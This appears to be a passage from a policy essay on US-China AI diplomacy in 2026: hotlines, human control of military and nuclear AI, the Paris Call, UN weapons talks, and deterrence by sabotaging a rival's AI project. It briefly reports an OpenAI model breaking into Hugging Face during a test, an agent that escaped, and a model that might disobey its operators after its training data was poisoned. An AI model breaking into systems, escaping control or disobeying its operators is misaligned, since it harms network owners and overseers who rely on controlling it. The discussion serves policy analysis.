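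Even these short texts use different names for AI. The American one refers throughout to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's State Council and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used only "AI". The name itself matters little, but the difference shows that two governments can give different accounts of the same talks.

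The channel could be useful if an AI agent did something its own government hadn't ordered. Suppose an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, much as an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. An early call explaining that nobody had ordered the break-in might stop China from treating it as an attack. But a government that had ordered a real attack could make the same claim. The call also helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Brundage adds that a hotline may be too slow for a clash between automated systems.

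Trump and Xi made a broader promise in November, when they met again in Shenzhen. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America reported that the promise did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

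Bessent's wording is open to interpretation. He also said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", a phrase that might not cover a drone attacking one truck or an AI agent shutting out an intruder. A human could be "involved" by planning a strike for a week or by clicking once to approve it. Trump and Xi were further apart on formal rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

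### A narrower promise about nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made more progress on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use them.

People usually argue for this by citing Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a warning that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more, so he didn't report the warning as an attack, and he was right. Scharre asks whether an AI system in Petrov's place would have made the same guess. It might have, but engineers would find it hard to prove beforehand that it would.

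Nobody can inspect a rival's launch software to check that the rival is keeping such a promise. Being unable to check matters less here than it would for a limit on AI training, because a state has its own reasons not to let faulty software start a nuclear war. A public promise could still help an officer resist pressure to automate.

Formal nuclear arms control is weak. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, but Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks in November, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

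### Paris and the United Nations

Wider agreements have attracted the countries and companies that find them easiest to accept. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could still help, because a company that learns how a rival's agent escaped can check its own agents for the same weakness.

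Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia among the opponents. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. The countries most willing to accept a ban are often those with the fewest autonomous weapons.

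Scharre told Rodriguez that a complete ban on the weapons was unrealistic because they are too useful. He would prefer something like the circuit breakers that pause a stock market, though he admits that no outside authority could impose a pause in a war. States could build some limits into their own systems. If cyber defences needed a person's approval to respond more severely than the attack they had suffered, a clash between two of them would be less likely to escalate. A state might adopt this rule even if others did not, since it also protects against mistakes by the state's own software, but its defences would lose some speed.

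### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a very different way to restrain a race. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Fujimoto and Benz explain that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. The rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then damage it covertly, for example by hacking a data centre's cooling system, before moving on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles.

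Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is attractive mainly because it requires no trust. Any state with good hackers could do it, and data centres are large and hard to hide. If no state expected a bid for dominance to succeed, states would have less to gain from racing, which makes restraint easier in most of the race models. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage would also have a reason to let others inspect its work.

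But sabotage alone would have to be very reliable to deter a state. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the state and the project costs 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, the project's expected value is (1 − q) × 100 − 10, which stays positive until q reaches 90%. If rivals also punish the state after sabotaging its project, with sanctions or further attacks that impose a loss of 40, the expected value falls to 90 − 140q, and sabotage needs to work only about 64% of the time. Punishment makes deterrence easier, but it is also more likely to start a wider conflict. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that threats of punishment are weaker when an attacker can act in secret, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

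Stuxnet shows that sabotage can damage a weapons-related program but may not stop it. It destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Iran also built up its own hacking forces, and American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped data from about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

Deterrence by sabotage would probably worsen cyber conflict even if it eased the race to superintelligence. Hackers can't rely on getting into a well-guarded data centre at short notice, so they have to break in beforehand and stay there, whereas a nuclear missile can deter an enemy from its silo. Each side would therefore spend peacetime inside the other's most important networks, and would want the best AI for breaking in and for finding intruders. Hidden code found in these networks would be as easy to mistake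 for an attack as hidden code in a military network.

Sabotage could also make the AI less safe. A developer that expected an attack might hide its work from outside researchers or hurry to finish before it came. Hackers who corrupted a model's training data to make it useless might make it dangerous instead. If the model later disobeyed its operators, they would have to work out whether the cause was their own mistake or an enemy's sabotage. Better protection against hackers would help, but it would also weaken the threat of sabotage that was supposed to restrain every side.

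Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. But the threat of sabotage will exist to some extent whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, because the United States and China already have hackers who could attempt it. The two governments could make the threat less dangerous by using the channel they agreed on in September to tell each other what they would treat as a bid for dominance. Otherwise, a company training an ordinary new model cannot know whether it has become a target.
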